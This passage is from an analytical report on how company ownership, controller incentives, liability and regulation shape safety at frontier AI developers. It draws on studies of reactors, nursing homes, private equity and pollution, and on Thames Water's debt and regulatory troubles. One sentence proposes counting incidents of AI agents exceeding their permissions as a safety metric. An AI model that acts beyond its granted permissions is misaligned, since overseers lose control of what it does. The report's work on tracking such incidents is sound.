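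Compulsory insurance is another remedy on Shavell's list. A fair premium for the full $1,000 billion would be $20 billion a year without the safeguard and $10 billion with it, so an insured developer would buy the safeguard. This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard exists. Otherwise the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, and the developer spends nothing on the safeguard, which may be less than it would have spent with its own money at risk. It is also hard to see who would insure a trillion-dollar loss.

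Safety regulation leaves a gap that insurance does not, because it sets rules for how to build a system safely but does not address whether anyone should build it. A developer that complies pays $2 billion for the safeguard and bears $1 billion of expected loss, so it will run any system that brings in more than $3 billion a year. The full cost to society, including the safeguard and the remaining risk, is $12 billion. If revenue measures the system's whole benefit, a compliant developer would run systems worth between $3 billion and $12 billion a year even though society would be better off without them.

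### What changes when owners lose their voice

The analysis so far has assumed that the firm has one owner who wants profit. When founders hold the deciding votes but only a small part of the shares, they bear only a small part of what their decisions cost the firm.

*Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) calculates how much value a company can lose when its controller receives only a fraction of the profits. Suppose a controller who receives a fraction *a* of the profits chooses between two projects, and one of them gives the controller a private benefit worth $1, which other shareholders don't receive. The controller loses only *a* dollars for each dollar of profit the company gives up, and so will accept a loss of profit of up to 1/*a* dollars to get the benefit. After counting the $1 that the controller gains, the company's total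 value falls by up to (1 − *a*)/*a* dollars.

| Controller's share of profits | Most profit given up for $1 of private benefit | Loss of total value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $2 | $1 |
| 20% | $5 | $4 |
| 10% | $10 | $9 |
| 5% | $20 | $19 |

The potential loss from a controller's choice of project grows much faster than the controller's share of the profits shrinks. Suppose the worse project gives the controller a private benefit worth 3% of the company. A controller with half the profits will reject the better project only if its advantage is under 3% of the company's value, but one with a tenth of the profits will reject it if its advantage is under 27%. For the same reason, controllers are reluctant to sell parts of the company or pay out spare cash, so Bebchuk and colleagues expect such companies to grow too large.

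The original argument concerned benefits such as deals between the company and its controller. The algebra applies equally well to a clear conscience or the fame of building a powerful system first, as long as these can be given a monetary value, so the result can favor safety or work against it.

In the earlier example, the safeguard costs the developer $1 billion a year more than it saves, so shareholders who care only about returns would refuse it. A controller who receives 10% of the profits bears $100 million of that cost and will buy the safeguard if avoiding a catastrophe is worth more than that to them personally. Suppose instead that the developer could lose $500 billion. The safeguard would save it $5 billion a year for $2 billion, so ordinary shareholders would want it. But the controller's share of the $3 billion gain is only $300 million. If the safeguard delays a release, and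 being first is worth more than $300 million to the controller, the company won't buy it.

A controller of the second kind is also harder to deter. If the controller of the developer with $100 billion to lose owns 10% of it and gets $100 million a year of personal satisfaction from skipping the safeguard, skipping it is worth $200 million a year to the controller, made up of that satisfaction and a tenth of the $1 billion saving. The controller bears only a tenth of any fine on the company, and the regulator detects the failure only 20% of the time, so each dollar of fine costs the controller two cents on average. The fine therefore has to be $10 billion, twice as much as before, and other shareholders would pay $9 billion of it.

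A penalty on the controller personally would require far less money. Adding a $500 million penalty on the controller to the original $5 billion penalty on the company would have the same effect, provided that the company could not reimburse the controller. Shavell makes the related point that prison can deter people who have too little money at stake, though he adds that it is costly for society to impose.

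According to Bebchuk and colleagues, legal protection for other shareholders and concern for reputation restrain controllers in practice. A controller who exploits investors pays more for capital next time. Frontier developers need a great deal of capital, so their reputation with investors should matter a lot. But if investors mainly want returns, this pressure will restrain cautious founders as well as reckless ones, because a controller who overspends on safety will also find it harder to raise money.

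### Owners who hold the whole market

Most large investors own small stakes in almost every company, so they may not want a developer to maximise its own profits. Armour and Gordon's 2012 lecture, *Corporate Governance and Systemic Externalities*, began from the standard view that managers should maximise the share price. It gave three conditions for this to serve society: share prices must reflect what is known about the company, investors must be able to spread their risks, and law and regulation must make the company pay for the social costs it causes.

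The last condition failed in the financial crisis. When a large bank collapsed, it caused far more harm than a court could make it pay for. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) adds that much of this harm fell on the bank's own shareholders, because they also owned shares in the other companies it damaged. Diversified shareholders should therefore want such a bank to take fewer risks than its managers or controllers do. In 2020, the legal scholar Madison Condon made a similar argument about climate change, that an investor with shares across the whole economy can gain by making an oil company cut its emissions, even if that company's shares fall.

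For the developer with at most $100 billion to lose, the safeguard has a net cost of $1 billion a year. A fund that owns 1% of the developer and 1% of every other listed company bears $10 million of that cost. If $400 billion of the accident's $1,000 billion harm would fall on other listed companies, halving the risk saves them an average of $4 billion a year, and the fund's share of that saving is $40 million. The fund would therefore want the safeguard, as it would whenever other listed companies stood to bear more than $100 billion of the harm. A founder whose shares are all in the developer has no such reason to buy it, however large the stake.

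This makes the loss of owner voice look more serious than it did when shareholders wanted only the developer's profits. But Global Solutions Initiative's *Addressing excessive risk taking in the financial sector* argues that a risk can be worth taking for a large financial firm's investors but not for the public. Schwarcz (2015), in *Misalignment*, likewise argues that rules that align managers with investors leave out the public's losses. A fund counts harm to companies, but it counts deaths or lost freedoms only if they also reduce profits, and those might be most of the harm from AI.

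The fund's other holdings can also give it a reason to oppose the safeguard. A diversified investor owns companies that sell chips and computing to AI developers, and many more that hope to save money by using AI. If the safeguard delayed a release and cost these companies more than $3 billion a year in lost profits, the fund would oppose it. Armour and Gordon's example of banks is simpler, because hardly any other company gains when a big bank takes reckless risks.

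Founders may be more cautious than funds about some accidents. A fund that owns shares in a thousand companies loses little if one fails, but a founder whose whole fortune is in that company would lose it. The founder would probably worry more about accidents that would ruin only the developer, and the fund more about accidents that would also harm other companies.

Where a founder holds the votes, the fund's preference has no effect. Armour and Gordon propose a remedy that does not depend on votes: making directors and officers personally liable at banks whose failure would damage the whole system. American courts normally defer to directors' business decisions, and Armour and Gordon think this leads to excessive risk-taking at those banks. They intend personal liability partly to support detailed safety rules and partly to replace them. At a founder-controlled developer, a similar rule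 would make the person who takes the decision liable, but someone would still have to bring the case and prove it using evidence that the company holds.

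## Comparisons of ownership types in regulated industries

Theory alone cannot settle which owners comply best with safety rules, because that depends on what each stands to gain and lose. Economists have therefore compared owners in industries where one regulator oversees several types of owner. Many of their studies concern private equity funds, which buy companies, usually with heavy borrowing, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. None of the studies below isolates the effect of a founder who holds most of the votes, so they provide only indirect evidence about frontier developers.

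Ownership types are hard to compare mainly because owners choose what they buy. If funds buy badly run factories that would have improved anyway, the new owner gets credit for the improvement. The better studies track the same site before and after a sale and compare how it changed with how similar sites that kept their owner changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any permanent difference between the two groups, but not one that begins around the time of the sale.

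### Reactors and factories, where accidents cost the owner money

When American states opened electricity generation to competition around 2000, utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sell power at market prices. Private investors owned both kinds of company, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set the safety rules for both. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after these transfers. The estimates below come from an earlier version in Hausman's dissertation, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), which covers 103 reactors. The 95% intervals are calculated from its standard errors.

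| Measure | Yearly average per reactor | Change after transfer | Change for a given level of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unplanned power changes | 0.86 | −17% (−36% to +6%) | −28% (−44% to −9%) |
| Fires | 0.07 | −46% (−77% to +25%) | −54% (−80% to +10%) |
| Serious enforcement actions | 0.44 | −35% (−60% to +6%) | −42% (−67% to −1%) |

Every interval for the overall change includes zero, so the data are stronger evidence against a large deterioration in two of the measures than for an improvement. The reactors also ran more of the time under their new owners, so there were more hours in which something could go wrong. Adjusting for this makes the estimated improvement larger and more certain. The adjusted figures are a better guide to how carefully the owners ran the plants, but people living near a reactor have more reason to care about the overall number of accidents.

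Hausman attributes the result to the cost of outages. A reactor is cheap to run once it is built, so its owner loses a lot of profit each day it is idle. A price-regulated utility could often pass part of that loss on to its customers, but the new owners could not. One of them, Entergy, flew a specialist and his equipment between reactors on the company jet to repair a generator. Where the same maintenance prevents both outages and accidents, an owner who does it to sell more electricity also makes the plant safer.

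The biggest weakness is that the data do not directly measure the risk of a meltdown. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a catastrophic one. This is less convincing for spent fuel storage or on-site security, which do little to keep a plant generating. The transferred reactors had also been performing badly before the transfers. From 1996 to 1998 they ran at 70% of capacity, compared with 82% for the others, and enforcement actions against them were rising, so they might have recovered somewhat under any owner. But the improvement grew in later years, and dropping any single plant from the analysis makes little difference, so a brief rebound probably does not explain all of it.

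American law also limits what a reactor's owner can lose. As of 2010, operators had to buy $375 million of insurance and pay up to about $112 million per reactor towards the cost of a larger accident at any plant. The federal government was responsible for the rest, so neither kind of owner would bear the full cost of a meltdown. Hausman's evidence mostly concerns accidents small enough for the owner to pay for.

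Workplace injuries are another kind of accident that costs owners money. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied injury rates after private equity funds bought listed American companies between 1997 and 2007. They matched 244 of these companies to 13,452 workplaces in a government injury survey, and compared those workplaces with others of similar size in the same industries. Injuries fell by 11% to 15% across their estimates, or up to one injury a year for every hundred workers. The fall began in the second year after the buyout and lasted at least until the fourth.

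Employers fill in the injury logs themselves, so a new owner might have left some injuries out. Cohn and colleagues therefore also looked at surprise inspections, and found that inspectors were less likely to cite a workplace for violations after a buyout. The funds also didn't seem to be just closing dangerous sites, since job losses were concentrated at the safer ones. However, buyers may have chosen companies whose safety was easy to improve.

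Leaving the stock market may have helped reduce injuries. They fell most at companies with many analysts and many shareholders who traded often, where managers had probably felt the most pressure to produce quick profits. In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues found no such fall when funds bought companies that were already unlisted. Executives they interviewed gave a different but compatible reason for the fall, that the new owners collected more information, sometimes including injury figures, and watched it more closely.

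*Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health*, which followed 56,000 Dutch employees, found no evidence that buyouts damaged employees' health. It did find that employees lost income and jobs, and that those in poorer health lost far more.

### Nursing homes, where worse care can still pay

Private equity did much worse in American nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that going to a home owned by a private equity fund raised a patient's risk of death by 11%. The 2023 revision of the study used records from 2000 to 2017 of 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Funds bought 1,674 of the roughly 12,400 homes in the data, all of them for-profit, so the study compares private equity funds with other for-profit owners rather than with charities.

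A simple before-and-after comparison gives a much smaller effect. Deaths during the stay or the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, about 2% of the usual rate. But the homes also took in healthier patients after a buyout, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues compared patients by how far they lived from a fund-owned home. Most patients choose a nearby home, and this distance had no visible connection with how ill they were. This comparison gave the 11% figure. The usual death rate works out to around 15%, so an 11% increase means one or two extra deaths for every hundred patients.

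The estimated increase in mortality is 2% or 11%, depending on the method. The 11% figure is right only if distance affects a patient's survival solely through the choice of home. The method also does not fully correct for funds choosing which homes to buy, so homes that no fund wanted might have fared differently. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, put the increase at 10%, which it converted into 20,150 deaths over twelve years. The estimated increase has barely changed since, but the death total is reliable only if the method is sound.

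The changes inside the homes make harm more plausible. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. Federal quality ratings fell, and patients had more pain and less mobility. Interest payments rose by more than 200%, and quality declined mainly in homes with larger financial liabilities and in those that depended most on Medicare. But the funds increased the number of registered nurses, who do the most medical work, and the sickest patients seem to have received care as good as before. The increase in deaths came mainly from relatively healthy patients, who may have needed the assistants more.

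Other research is less alarming. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five chains in Ohio that found little evidence of worse care, though it did not examine deaths. Another study found that private equity increased nurse staffing where homes faced strong competition and reduced it where they did not. During the Covid-19 pandemic, homes owned by funds did at least as well as others.

More recent evidence on hospitals is consistent with the nursing-home result. A review by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026) cites findings that private equity raised complications among hospital patients by 25% and cut staff by 11.6%. The review also cites an 11% increase in nursing-home deaths, but this is probably Gupta and colleagues' own estimate, so it doesn't independently confirm their result.

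### Pollution and unlisted companies

Greenhouse gas emissions harm people who are neither workers nor customers of the polluting company, which makes them a closer parallel to some harms from AI. *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Shive and Forster, 2020) compared listed American companies with two kinds of privately held company from 2007 to 2016. Those owned by private equity funds polluted about as much as listed companies. Independent ones polluted less, and regulators penalised them less often.

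In the 2019 manuscript, Shive and Forster estimate that an independent company emitted 33% less than a comparable listed one, and 72% less in a programme that covers the largest emitters. The difference remained statistically significant when they paired each unlisted company with the listed company closest in size in the same industry. The evidence on penalties was weaker, because in the paired sample only the most serious type, court action, was significantly rarer at unlisted companies.

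These estimates rely heavily on statistical adjustment. Before any adjustment, independent companies emitted more per dollar of revenue than listed ones. Among electricity companies, where output is easier to measure, the estimated gap in favor of independent companies was only about 17%. Adjusting for the age of the generators halved the gap and, in some versions of the analysis, left it statistically insignificant. Independent companies may therefore own newer equipment for reasons unrelated to concern about emissions.

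"Independent" also covers different kinds of owners. Many of the unlisted energy companies are cooperatives owned by their customers, and one ethanol producer in the sample belongs mainly to farmers. Such owners may live near the plant. We can learn little from them about a company owned by a founder and venture capital funds.

Theories disagree about whether dispersed ownership makes companies pollute more. Shive and Forster discuss the idea that scattered shareholders feel little personal responsibility and so let a company put profit above all else. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* predicts the opposite. Like a controller who receives only a fraction of the profits, a small shareholder bears little of the cost of cutting pollution but gets the same benefit as a large one, and so is more likely to vote for it. Shive and Forster's data on listed companies give this prediction some support,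 because companies emitted less when mutual funds, which usually hold small stakes, owned more of their shares. But the funds may simply have invested in cleaner companies.

Disclosure alone did not seem to reduce emissions. Among unlisted companies, those required to file public annual reports emitted more than those that were not, though the reports are unlikely to be the cause because the companies filing them were mostly the biggest energy producers.

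### State owners and private buyers

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) found that government-owned facilities in the United States violated the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act significantly more often than privately owned ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalise them for it. This suggests that the profit motive is not the main cause of violations. According to a university release quoted by the Cato Institute, the study's sample included more than 3,000 power plants, with records from 2000 to 2011 for power plants and hospitals and from 2010 to 2013 for water utilities.

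This study compares different facilities, so hidden differences between them could bias its results more than Hausman's. For example, governments may run older plants or serve poorer towns. The records also include only detected violations. If regulators inspect public facilities less strictly as well as punishing them less, the true gap is wider than the recorded one.

In an article for LSE, Konisky and Teodoro suggest why regulators are lenient with public agencies. Regulators may depend on an agency for an essential service, or see its managers as fellow public servants, and they expect the agency to win if it appeals to judges or legislators. Only the second reason is specific to government ownership. A private company that supplies something the government badly needs, and has allies in the legislature, might get similar treatment.

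Selling a public facility does not reliably improve it. In *All Clear for Takeoff*, Howell, Jang and colleagues (2024) studied airports around the world over 25 years and found that privatisation in general did not improve them. Airports bought by private equity funds were an exception, with strong and lasting gains in efficiency, traffic and quality. Because buyers choose which airports to bid for, they looked at close auctions in which both private equity funds and other companies bid, so either could easily have won. These auctions provide less evidence about airports that only one kind of buyer wanted.

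The funds made money by expanding. In a 2022 version of the study, Howell and colleagues found that the funds raised prices and invested in new capacity, with no evidence of layoffs or cost-cutting. The gains were concentrated at airports with a competitor nearby, a long lease and a less corrupt local government. The journal version, published in July 2026, keeps the main finding and, according to the abstract of *All Clear for Takeoff*, also reports benefits for the local economy. But efficiency, traffic and quality of service do not measure safety or compliance, so the study mainly shows how good incentives can benefit customers.

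### What seems to explain the differences

Nursing homes fit the explanation that owners with heavy debts or short horizons do harm wherever quality is hard to observe, but the other studies support only parts of it. Many nursing home patients are frail and cannot judge the care beforehand, and the funds that own the homes borrow heavily and plan to sell. The private-prison model, which concerns quality that a contract leaves unspecified, also predicts harmful cuts in this setting.

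The evidence on debt, which includes the nursing-home result, is the most consistent. Cohn and colleagues found that injuries fell less after buyouts that used more borrowed money, although they had the relevant data for only some of the buyouts. Among the largest emitters, a rise of one percentage point in the ratio of debt to assets went with about 2% higher emissions. These findings do not prove that debt causes harm, since a struggling company may both borrow more and maintain its equipment badly. Debt is also not the only factor, because injuries fell after buyouts even though buyouts usually add a lot of debt.

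The effect of owners' short horizons on safety is harder to judge. Airports did better under long leases, and Hausman (2014) warns in a summary of her research that the owner of a reactor near permanent closure might skip repairs. But private equity funds, which plan to sell within a few years, reduced injuries at companies whose previous shareholders could sell at any time. The effect may depend on whether the next buyer will pay for safety. Companies whose injury rates fell more were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell.

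How much an owner loses when safety gets worse fits the results better than observation alone, which explains little. The government publishes quality ratings for nursing homes, but patients hardly respond to them. Instruments at the largest power plants measure emissions hourly, and companies owned by private equity still polluted about as much as listed ones.

| Setting | Comparison | Result | What a lapse costs the owner |
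| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactors | Market-price owner against regulated utility | Safety similar or better | Large losses whenever the plant is shut |
| Workplaces | Private equity against previous listed ownership | Fewer injuries | Fines, and perhaps a lower resale value |
| Nursing homes | Private equity against other for-profit owners | More deaths | Little revenue, as patients rarely react to ratings |
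| Greenhouse gases | Private equity against listed ownership | No clear difference | Usually little |
| Power plants, hospitals and water utilities | Government against private ownership | More violations | Less than it costs a private owner, as penalties are rarer |

Profit-seeking owners respond strongly to these costs, which would explain why private equity made factories safer but nursing homes more dangerous. It does not explain why independent unlisted companies emitted less when emitting cost them little, unless the statistical adjustments missed something. Their owners may have cared more about emissions. The explanation was also fitted to the results after the fact, and results from so few industries could fit several others.

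An owner may bear too little of the cost of a harm even when the harm is visible. Chen and Wittry (2026), who study how corporate governance affects harms that regulators find hard to observe, give the example of drug companies that market opioids aggressively. The resulting addiction and overdoses can cost society far more than the companies are legally liable for.

### How far the results carry over to frontier AI

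Like a reactor owner, a frontier developer loses sales when its service is offline, and customers who need reliable software may leave, so it has good reason to prevent outages whoever owns it. A developer looks more like a nursing home owner when faults harm only outsiders, because those faults do not interrupt the service, and a safeguard that makes a model refuse more requests may annoy paying customers.

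A regulator can make hidden faults expensive for owners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors permanently at plants and can order an unsafe reactor to shut down, so a safety violation can lead to lost revenue. Hausman says her result relies heavily on this power and might not hold under weaker regulation. A regulator that could suspend an AI model would give developers a similar reason to maintain safety, provided it could recognise a dangerous model. That is harder than recognising an unsafe reactor, because a reactor's design stays much the same for decades, while a frontier model may be out of date in months.

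The findings on debt are also relevant to Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease computing. The company probably has to pay most of this money whether or not a release goes well, even though the commitments are not loans. Large fixed payments could make a delay for safety testing harder to afford. A developer that is losing money fast may also have too little expected future profit to make caution worthwhile, as with the owner of a reactor near the end of its life.

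Cohn and colleagues' results lend some support to Sam Altman's view that certain things are easier away from public markets. But when the companies in their sample left the stock market, they also gained an owner with full control, a strong interest in the resale price and a habit of demanding figures from managers. An unlisted developer whose founder answers to nobody has the advantage of being off the stock market but lacks such an owner. Workers' injuries also appear in a company's own records, whereas a developer may never learn of all the harm its models do to strangers.

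Konisky and Teodoro's work suggests a risk that exists whoever owns the developer. A government that wants a model such as Mythos Preview for cyber defence may hesitate to suspend it, just as a regulator may hesitate to fine a town's only water utility.

The greatest obstacle to applying these findings to AI is the lack of a long safety record. Hausman's data from 1996 to 2009 contain 1,442 yearly observations of individual reactors, and five frontier developers would need about 288 years to produce as many. The NRC also defined and recorded the same kinds of event throughout the period. Even with these data, Hausman could not rule out a small increase in unplanned power changes.

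Developers could produce usable data faster if someone counted frequent events, such as AI agents exceeding their permissions, under a common definition. But the products change so quickly that a fall in incidents might reflect a new model rather than a more careful company. Comparing SpaceX and Anthropic before and after their stock market listings would have the same problem. With new models arriving throughout and so few companies to compare, it would be very difficult to tell whether listing had made either one safer.

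## Case histories of privately held infrastructure

Following one company over several years can show how oversight breaks down, which comparisons of many owners reveal little about. This section covers three privately held operators: Thames Water, which supplies London; Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast; and Starlink, the satellite internet service that SpaceX ran for years before listing its shares. Users could not quickly replace any of the three. In each case, a public authority had more power than it used or could have obtained more by signing a contract sooner.

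### Thames Water's owners and their debts

Thames Water has around 16 million customers in London and the South East of England, and households there cannot choose another supplier. In December 2006 a consortium led by funds of the Australian financial group Macquarie bought the company from the German utility RWE through a holding company, Kemble Water. IJGlobal's *Thames Water* puts the price at £8 billion, with £3.9 billion of debt financing. Other investors joined later, including a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which bought a 9.9% stake from Macquarie. Macquarie sold its last shares in 2017, leaving pension funds and other large investors in control.

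During Macquarie's ownership the company's debt grew from about £6 billion to about £11 billion. Heavy borrowing can make a safe business very profitable for its owners. Suppose a company's assets are worth £100 and earn 6% a year, while lenders charge 4%. Owners who put in £50 and borrow the rest pay £2 of interest and keep £4, a return of 8%. Owners who put in £15 and borrow £85 pay £3.40 and keep £2.60, a return of 17%. If the assets earn only 3%, the first owners still make £1, but the second lose 40p. A water company with that much debt can absorb only small losses in a bad year, when it must still repair its customers' pipes.

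Macquarie's *Thames Water* argues that the borrowing was proportionate because the company's regulated asset base also more than doubled, to about £13 billion. The asset base is the value of the pipes and treatment works on which the regulator lets the company earn a return. Macquarie also claims that Thames invested more per customer in those years than any other water company in England and Wales. According to a letter from Macquarie, the underlying investors received £1.1 billion in dividends between 2006 and 2017, an average yield of about 5% a year.

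Those figures make it hard to argue that the owners took the money and built nothing, but they are less reassuring than they look. The regulator raises the asset base with inflation, so part of its growth was not new investment. The dividend yield excludes any gains investors made by selling their shares. Debt of £11 billion was about 85% of the £12.9 billion in assets, close to the level of the riskier company in the example. Macquarie's strongest argument is that Thames kept an investment-grade credit rating throughout, above the minimum the regulator required, so if that much debt was reckless, the regulator's test was not enough to identify it.

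### Ring-fencing and the dividend rules

The regulator was Ofwat, which sets water companies' prices every five years and enforces the conditions of their licences. Some of these conditions create a ring-fence, a legal barrier between the water company and the companies that own it. The water company must keep enough money, staff and equipment to run the service by itself. It may not lend to its parent or guarantee the parent's debts without Ofwat's consent, and it must maintain an investment-grade credit rating.

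If the parent company borrows £1 billion at 8%, it owes £80 million of interest a year, which it can pay only from the water company's dividends. If the dividends stop, the parent defaults, and its lenders can take over its shares but cannot seize the pipes or the water company's bank account. This is roughly what happened in April 2024, when Thames's parent, Kemble Water Finance, defaulted and Thames continued to supply water. Sharecast's *Macquarie emerges as a lender to Thames Water parent* (2024) reports that Macquarie was by then among the parent's lenders, seven years after it stopped being an owner.

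But a ring-fence does not protect a company from its own debt, and Thames Water had borrowed most of its billions itself. Its parent company also still has a strong reason to keep taking dividends, regardless of the condition of the pipes.

Ofwat had recognised years earlier that it could not rely on Thames's own reports alone. After an investigation into leaks in 2018, it made the company promise externally audited evidence that it had adequate resources, systems and controls. Thames also had to review how its own board and Kemble's were governed. Ofwat could see the finances in some detail and demand better evidence, but until 2023 it had no rule tying dividends to company performance.

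That rule, Condition P30 of the licence, took effect in May 2023. Five months later Thames paid its holding company £37.5 million, and in March 2024 it declared a further £158.3 million. About £27.1 million of the second amount went to pension schemes, which Ofwat (2024) accepted. The other £131.3 million consisted of tax losses, which a company can set against later profits to reduce its tax bill. Thames gave these losses to other companies in the Kemble group, so it could no longer use them. Ofwat reasoned that Thames's customers would eventually have paid for the missing tax relief.

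Ofwat decided that both payments broke the rule and imposed a penalty of £18.2 million. It also said it would recover the value of the tax losses by adjusting the prices Thames may charge. The Water Report's *Thames spared enforcement but is hit with £18m fine for dividend payments* (2024) notes that the penalty was 0.75% of relevant turnover, reduced from 1% because Ofwat had never used the power before. Thames Water replied that it had declared the dividends after considering its legal and regulatory obligations.

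A different restriction worked faster than Ofwat's decision on the two disputed dividends, which came in May 2025, nineteen months after the first was paid. In April 2024 a downgrade of Thames's credit rating put the company into "cash lock-up", and since then it has needed Ofwat's approval before paying any dividend. Ofwat did not have to investigate or prove that a payment was wrong, because the licence sets the trigger in advance and the company has to justify paying. But the downgrade came a month after the last disputed dividend, so the lock-up did not prevent either payment.

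### Why it is hard to punish a company that has to keep running

On the same day in May 2025, Ofwat fined Thames another £104.5 million over its sewage works and storm overflows, which release untreated sewage when sewers fill up. BBC's *Thames Water fined £122.7m in biggest ever penalty* reports that Ofwat said the company and its investors would pay, not customers. Thames pointed out that Ofwat was ordering repairs that its own price settlement had not fully funded.

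Both fines were due that August. Thames applied for more time, and Ofwat (2025) agreed to take 20%, or £24.5 million, by the end of September. The remaining 80% is due after a financial restructuring, after the company leaves special administration, or on 31 March 2030, whichever comes first. Katz (2025), a government minister, confirmed in *Letter from Lord Katz to Baroness Blower 13 November 2025* that Thames had paid the first part. Ofwat deferred most of its largest ever penalty because it was also trying to help the company find investors.

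A fine on an ordinary company hurts its owners, and if it ruins the company, customers go elsewhere. Thames Water's shareholders cancelled further investment and withdrew in 2024. After that, any fine Ofwat collected would come from lenders the company was asking for more money, or from the budget for fixing the sewers. The company and its lenders knew that Ofwat could not let the water supply stop, so the threat of a ruinous fine was not credible.

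Members of Parliament describe a "doom loop" in which fines leave a failing company with less money to improve, which leads to more fines. In *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation prevents repeat* (2026), the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (EFRA) Committee expects Thames Water to incur over £900 million of penalties in five years.

That is about £180 million a year. The loop is probably weaker than its name suggests. Thames invested £1.52 billion in the six months to September 2026, so the penalties would equal roughly 6% of its investment. One extra percentage point of interest on its £19.81 billion of debt would cost more, at £198 million a year. Fines did not cause Thames's current position, but they may well deter a new investor, who would be paying for somebody else's failures.

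Ofwat has sometimes tried to make companies spend money on repairs or compensation instead of fines. It once proposed to fine Thames Water £1 in return for promises that included an £11.1 million compensation package. Yorkshire Water agreed to a £40 million package, most of it for work on its worst storm overflows, and Northumbrian Water agreed to one of £15.7 million. These agreements avoid taking money out of the service. But they depend on the company still being able to afford them, and an owner who expects to negotiate later has less reason to be careful now.

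### Special administration and the creditors

Britain uses special administration to keep essential services running when their operators fail. For a water company, ministers or Ofwat ask the High Court to appoint an administrator, on the ground that the company is insolvent or is failing to carry out its basic functions. The administrator runs the company while restructuring it and looking for a buyer. Maintaining the service takes priority over the interests of creditors, which are the main concern in an ordinary insolvency. Shareholders may lose everything, and creditors may have to accept less than they are owed. The government may have to provide money at the start, and may recover it when the company is sold.

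The threat of the procedure should make owners behave well, but it hasn't because the grounds for using it are so uncertain. According to the EFRA Committee, the rules on poor performance are so vague that an application based on them would risk a legal battle, which leaves insolvency as the only credible trigger. Westminster Brief's *Future of Thames Water* records a Commons debate in which one MP urged ministers to use the insolvency route for the same reason, and said it would also strengthen the administrator's position against creditors.

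The government's most reliable route to taking over Thames Water requires the company to be insolvent, so its lenders can block that route by continuing to lend. In September 2026 the committee expected Thames to run out of money at the end of the year. Within weeks its lenders agreed to lend another £2.4 billion, on top of an existing £3 billion emergency loan, and the company now has enough to last until autumn 2027. LBC's *Thames Water unveils proposals to push back debts due* reports that holders of more than £12 billion of its debt have also agreed to wait until March 2028 for repayment.

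The lenders are a consortium of more than 100 creditors called London & Valley Water, which includes the American firms Elliott Management and Apollo. They have no shareholder votes, so they aren't controllers in the usual sense, and the law doesn't require the background checks on them that it requires on shareholders. The committee calls this a loophole. In Eastern Eye's *Could Thames Water’s £10bn rescue deal leave Britain with an even bigger*, the consortium replies that it has never controlled Thames or received dividends from it, and that its members stepped in to keep investment going. That is true of the past, but Thames needs its lenders' consent to survive the year, so its board isn't really in control either.

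The one government power that worked, at least partly, was the power to refuse the consortium's offer. Ministers had preferred a private rescue all along. When the American private equity firm KKR withdrew in June 2025, a minister told Parliament that the government still wanted a market-led solution but was prepared to use special administration (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A year later the then environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, judged the creditors' plan too weak, and they submitted a better one on 1 December 2026. The terms below are from LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing*.

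| Term | Earlier plan | Plan of December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of debt written off | 30% | 40%, or £6.4 billion |
| Fund for fixing problems | £858 million | £1.47 billion |
| Spending in the next regulatory period | £20.4 billion | £21.1 billion |

If both percentages apply to the same £16 billion of debt, the refusal cost the creditors another £1.6 billion. The creditors also promise £3.5 billion of new equity, no dividends during a turnaround of nearly ten years, and a "golden share" that lets the government veto a foreign takeover or major asset sale. In return, they want Ofwat to temporarily waive some penalties. The committee had already objected to any such relief because the public would see it as a reward for failure. Thames's board supports the plan as the fastest way to recover.

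As of early December, Ofwat is reviewing the offer and expects to decide early in the new year. The government can veto the offer. LBC's *Profits fall and debts rise for Thames Water in heatwave-hit first half* reports that Thames Water had 77 supply failures in six months, compared with about 25 in a normal full year, after the hottest British summer on record. But sewage spills fell by 18% on a like-for-like basis.

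### How far Ofwat was to blame

Thames Water's chief executive, Chris Weston, told MPs that the company had "absolutely got it wrong" and that having five chief executives in five years had not helped. But he said the fundamental problem was the regulatory regime, according to a UK Parliament transcript. He had an interest in saying so, since he was asking the regulator for better terms, but others with less to gain largely agreed.

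The government had asked an Independent Water Commission to review the whole sector. The Water Network's *Five key takeaways from the landmark water sector review* quotes the Commission's finding that Ofwat relied mainly on statistical comparisons across the industry to set prices and incentives. These comparisons estimate what an efficient company would spend, which helps Ofwat challenge a company that exaggerates its costs, but they are much less useful for discovering that a particular company has worn-out pipes or too much debt. The Commission wanted supervisors who know each company individually and a requirement that companies map the condition of their pipes and plants.

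The Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025), published in July, made 88 recommendations, by the count of the Institute for Government, a British think tank. It recommended abolishing Ofwat but keeping the five-yearly price reviews. Ministers accepted the abolition the same day, according to *A change in course for the water industry* (2025) by the law firm CMS. Parliament had already amended special administration earlier that year, as the law firm Slaughter and May (2025) notes. In September 2026, MPs were still complaining that they could not see special administration being used for bad performance alone.

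In November, the EFRA Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026) called for a new legal framework by 2030, with quicker turnaround regimes and a real threat of special administration rather than ever larger fines. The committee's *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* adds that companies had failed to reduce sewage pollution for many years while complying with the rules. Part of the failure was therefore in what the rules required. The MPs also worry about the proposed remedy, because supervisors who work closely with a company could end up serving its interests. They ask for strict limits on staff moving between supervisor and company.

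### Colonial Pipeline

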